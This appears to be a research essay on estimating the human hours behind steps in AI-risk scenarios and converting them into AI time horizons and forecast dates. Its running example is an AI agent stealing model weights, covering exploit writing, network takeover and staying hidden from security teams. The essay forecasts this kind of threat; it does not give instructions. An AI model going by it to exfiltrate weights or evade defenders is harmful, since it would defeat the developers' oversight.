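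A judged time is therefore nearly as good as one timed attempt, and takes far less effort. Using both is better still. If their errors are independent, the best average on a logarithmic scale weights the timing 64% and the judgement 36%. A timing of 10 hours and a judgement of 20 hours then combine to about 12.8 hours, and 80% of such combinations should come within a factor of 2.2 of the true time.

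METR could check judgements only on tasks that somebody had finished. It mostly needs judgements for tasks that people failed or never tried, which are the tasks most like scenario steps. A factor of four is probably too small a margin of error for those tasks.

### Widths and biases

The second column of the table below gives the factor by which an answer could be wrong in either direction, at roughly 90% confidence where the evidence allows.

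| Method | Could be off by | Main bias | Makes a step look | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed attempts | 2 with three finishers | newcomers must learn their surroundings | too long for insiders, by 5 to 18 times on short repairs | self-contained work of up to a few days that a program can check |
| Expert judgement | 6, or 11 for the Automated Coder | people plan for things going well | too short, by about 20% on projects over 100 hours | parts that resemble jobs the expert has done |
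| Comparable projects | 5 for weight theft, 45 for Stuxnet | payrolls include work that many people shared | too long | large projects with staff records |
| Historical campaigns | 4 per person, 40 for total labour | dates include waiting but leave out preparation | too long or too short | steps that somebody tries to stop |
| Rough calculation | 3 to 12 | the analyst forgets a part | too short | steps without a precedent |

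The figure for timings is METR's spread, reduced to account for three finishers. The 6 for experts is METR's factor of four, widened from 80% to 90% confidence. The other figures are half the width, on a logarithmic scale, of ranges given earlier. For example, the Stuxnet estimates run from 5,000 to 10 million person-hours, a factor of about 45 either side of the middle.

More evidence narrows some of these ranges but not others. The first reflects differences between workers, so timing more people narrows it. Finding more projects like Stuxnet might not narrow the third at all, because that range mostly reflects disagreement about which work to count. An analyst can settle that in advance by choosing whether to count total labour or only the longest piece one person must do, and whether to include spying in the step.

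### Stealing a model's weights, by each method

Suppose an AI has to steal a model's weights from a company whose security would stop a criminal group but not a leading state group. Nobody has timed or published hours for such a theft, so each method has to rely on evidence from similar tasks.

The rough calculation adds RAND's 125 working hours to write an exploit to AISI's 20 hours to take over a simulated company network, then doubles the sum for secrecy, as the Stuxnet analysis suggests. The result is 290 hours. If the sum could be off by a factor of 2.5 and the doubling by a factor of 2 (both guesses), the range is about 90 to 900 hours. The calculation leaves out the time to find the flaw and copy out the weights, so it is more likely to be too low than too high.

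| Method | What the figure covers | Total person-hours | Hours for one person | Chance for an agent with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed attempts | the longest of AISI's short security tasks | 12 | 12 | 74% |
| Expert judgement | taking over a network with no defenders | 20 | 20 | 65% |
| Rough calculation | an exploit and a takeover, done secretly | 290 | 290 | 15% |
| Comparable projects | the attackers RAND describes | 7,500–200,000 | 750–2,000 | 3–7% |
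| Historical campaigns | the SolarWinds breach | 2,500–3.9 million | 250–3,900 | 2–17% |

The 12 hours is the least secure of these as a timing, because AISI has timed few of its longest tasks.

The low and high figures are for different tasks. AISI's undefended exercise starts inside the network, whereas the SolarWinds attackers had to get into a supplier, choose among its customers, and stay hidden for over a year while reading what they stole. A thief who wants one set of files could skip much of that. RAND's figures are for the resources available to an attacker, so a theft by such a group might take far less.

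RAND's figures and the SolarWinds figures agree fairly well on hours per person, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate. RAND's experts presumably had operations like SolarWinds in mind when they helped define the tiers. Both figures also come from multiplying a campaign's length by a working week, which gives something like a thousand hours for any operation that lasts between several months and two years.

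The AI's starting point affects the estimate more than the choice of method does. An agent that already works inside the company may not need an exploit. If taking over the network takes a person 20 hours, doubling that for secrecy gives 40 hours, and an agent with a 40-hour time horizon would have an even chance of succeeding. That probably overstates its chance, because a real security team would be watching. None of the five methods estimates how many hours it would take to stay hidden from people who are looking.

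An AI outside the company would have to get in first, so in that case the 290 hours are closer to a minimum and the campaign figures are more relevant.

### Whether the biases cancel

Two biases can cancel only if they affect the same number. For example, newcomers' slowness affects timings and optimism about plans affects forecasts, so these biases can't cancel unless an analyst combines timings with forecasts.

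METR's time horizons contain errors in both directions. Leaving out failed attempts makes the horizons too short, and ErnestScribbler's correction raises them by 28 to 47%. Random error tends to make the estimates for the longest tasks too long. A task rated at 16 hours is more likely to be a 12-hour task that METR overestimated than a 20-hour task that it underestimated, because a set of tests contains more of the shorter tasks.

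METR estimated how random error in its task times affects the horizons by adding more error, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to times without error. The correction lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

Together, the two corrections turn a 40-hour horizon into one of 36 to 41 hours, so they nearly cancel, though this may be luck. Across METR's full range, the corrected horizon could be anywhere from 20 to 59 hours, and nobody has made both corrections in a single analysis.

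The newcomers' slowness cancels out in a different way, when an analyst estimates how long a step would take a skilled newcomer and compares that with a horizon also based on newcomers. Both figures are too long for an insider, but the comparison is fair. It is unfair if the bias differs between short and long tasks, as Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*. Witkin expects specialists to be only a little faster than newcomers at very short tasks but much faster at long ones. METR's long tasks would then be shorter than they look, and progress would be slower than it looks.

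Some of Witkin's own evidence suggests that progress is faster than METR's trend, not slower. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Like other time lost to being new to a task, that overhead is a much smaller share of a long task, so it inflates the measured times of short tasks more.

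Witkin also objects to the pay. People earned $50 to $100 an hour, and only the fastest finisher got the speed bonus, so most could earn more by working slowly. Nobody has measured how much longer this made the tasks look. If it slowed everyone by the same proportion, an analyst who times people on a scenario step could cancel the effect in the comparison by paying them the same way.

The biases in records of large projects are too unequal to cancel. In the secret data centre example, comparing a time horizon with the total of 25,000 person-hours, instead of the 1,500 hours one person could have worked, makes the step look at least 17 times too long, before any allowance for coordination. Even if counting failed projects tripled the labour behind each success, the step would still look about six times too long.

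Experts' estimates err the other way and are too low. A 20% overrun is small, but experts and test builders usually imagine a task without an opponent, and their estimates don't allow for the time one would add. So figures for whole teams and campaigns make AI look further from being able to do a step than it is, and figures for isolated parts make it look closer.

Averaging the two kinds of estimate does not solve the problem. The geometric mean of AISI's 20 hours and the 100,000 hours in the middle of the SolarWinds range is about 1,400 hours, which is close to the figures for one person only by accident. If the historical estimate had assumed a tenth as many attackers, the average would have been about 450 hours, even though each attacker's work would be the same.

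Converting every estimate to hours for one person narrows the gap more. 100,000 hours is 5,000 times as long as 20 hours, but the middle of RAND's range for one person, roughly 1,200 hours, is only about 60 times as long. Much of the remaining gap comes from differences in the defenders and the starting point, which an analyst can at least describe.

### Whether longer for people means harder for AI

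All five methods estimate how many hours a task would take people. Those estimates are useful here only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. There is good evidence of this for software tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time experts took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. It suggested this was because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single one.

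If that were the whole explanation, success would fall much faster with task length than it does on METR's curve. Suppose a task is a chain of equally risky steps, and its length is the number of steps. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of getting through each 40 hours of work, so its chance of completing a 320-hour task is 0.5 to the power 8, or 0.4%. METR's curve gives 14%. The real data fit METR's curve better, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI.

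Nguyen and Fithian examined those differences using results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models succeeded at it, and fitted a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty. On groups of tasks left out of the fitting, the curve predicted success better than METR's straight line on all 12 of their measures.

Because the curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time METR saw people spend reading instructions on short tasks may partly explain this. If reading takes 25 to 75% of the time, two tasks that both take 10 minutes could contain 2.5 and 7.5 minutes of real work.

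The flat stretch affects scenario work mainly when an analyst breaks a step into very small pieces. Knowing whether a person takes 5 minutes or 20 to open an account is little help in predicting whether an AI can do it.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. In 83% of these sets of attempts, the model succeeded every time or failed every time. The figure would be about 60% if a task's length fixed the chance of success and each attempt were independent. A model usually either can do a task or can't, and the task's length alone doesn't determine which. So a 14% chance at a 320-hour step probably means that the agent could do about one in seven steps of that length fairly reliably.

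Nguyen and Fithian judge that, across METR's software tasks as a whole, the time a task takes people still strongly predicts how difficult it is for AI. But those tasks take people about 30 hours at most, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising as steadily for longer ones. There could be another range where it levels off or rises steeply.

#### Other kinds of work

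Outside software, the hours may need a different scale. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same kind of curve to nine sets of tests and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. In one of the computer-use tests, about 75% of the failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks, which have little to do with how long the task takes a person. Still, the horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, roughly two years behind.

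The gap is larger for physical tasks. METR's Thomas Kwa estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee, when models of that generation had horizons of hours in software. A scenario step that includes setting up hardware would need a separate scale for that part.

Some tests have no usable scale. METR drops a test if, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Questions about videos fell short of that threshold. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If we treat the videos in the two groups as 1 and 45 minutes long, each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.15.

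METR's explanation is that a question about an hour of film may depend on only three moments in it, so the number of steps hardly grows with the length. People with a video player wouldn't watch the whole hour. A historical campaign's duration may mislead in the same way, because an intruder who stays in a network for 400 days has not necessarily done more difficult things than one who stays for 40.

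Price can also be a misleading guide to hours. SWE-Lancer is a test made from real freelance programming jobs with known payments. METR expected pay to be a decent stand-in for hours, but found no significant link between a job's price and whether OpenAI's model o1 completed it. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know why. The result covers one model and fairly small jobs, and price is only a proxy for hours, but it is a reason for caution about figures that start from a budget, such as most of those for Stuxnet.

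Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues, which also found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Many steps in a scenario, such as finding customers or persuading a supplier, are more like those tasks than like METR's.

#### Judgement and messy work

Models do worst relative to people on tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. Newsroom America reports that in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, no AI-designed evaluation proved useful and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, according to the same report, is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers. This works well for code and mathematics but is hard to do when success is ill-defined or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI found that recent progress had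 sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

Even within one AI company, agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). On METR's curve, success would fall that much if tasks became 16 times longer. If the two kinds of task take people about equally long, an estimate in hours would miss all of that difference.

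*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google with performance on tests, using figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from Google. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolated from test scores were 33 times longer than those OpenAI's agents achieved on internal work, and 41 times longer than those Google's agents achieved. Naam also compares OpenAI's figure with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model in September. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal work at about 12 minutes.

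Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. If this and the 12 minutes describe the same agents, their success falls more slowly with task length than it does on METR's tests. The β in METR's formula would be about 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the 50% horizon would be about 2 hours. Extending that curve to a 320-hour step gives a 5% chance of success, compared with 14% for an agent with a 40-hour horizon on tests. The horizon is about 19 times shorter, but because length would matter less in real work, the chance at this step falls only to about a third of the test-based estimate.

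Naam's ratios may exaggerate the gap, because the horizons from tests are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability. Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. But test tasks are easier to score than real ones, which makes them easier to train for, and METR expects tests to be easier than real work in the same field.

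An analyst can therefore rely on hours most for the parts of a step that resemble programming, such as writing an exploit, less for parts that involve clicking through websites, and least for parts that depend on judging people or choosing a strategy.

### What an error costs in months

If horizons keep doubling every d months, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of F shifts the expected date by d × log₂F months. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which is about 12 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months and about 23 months at the earlier pace of one every seven. The January figures from METR (2026) give doubling times in between, 131 days for models since 2023 and 197 days over the whole period, which make the shift 14 or 21 months.

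For the weight theft, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has already passed the 20 hours estimated for the undefended network. At the 3.6-month doubling pace, it would reach 290 hours in about 10 months and 1,200 hours, the middle of RAND's range for one person, in about 18 months. An analyst who mistakenly used the total of 39,000 person-hours would expect to wait three years, 18 months too long. Overestimating is the more dangerous error, because the AI would be ready before anyone expected it.

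For distant steps, the doubling pace matters more than the estimate of hours. At seven months per doubling, the agent would reach 1,200 hours in about 34 months instead of 18. That difference of about 16 months is larger than the shift a tenfold error in the hours would cause at the faster pace.

Using the wrong scale can also cause a large error. If a step depends on visual computer use and horizons there are still 40 to 100 times shorter, the expected date is 19 to 24 months later. Nobody can yet estimate a date for designing useful evaluations, because no model has succeeded at it and there is no measured horizon to extrapolate from.
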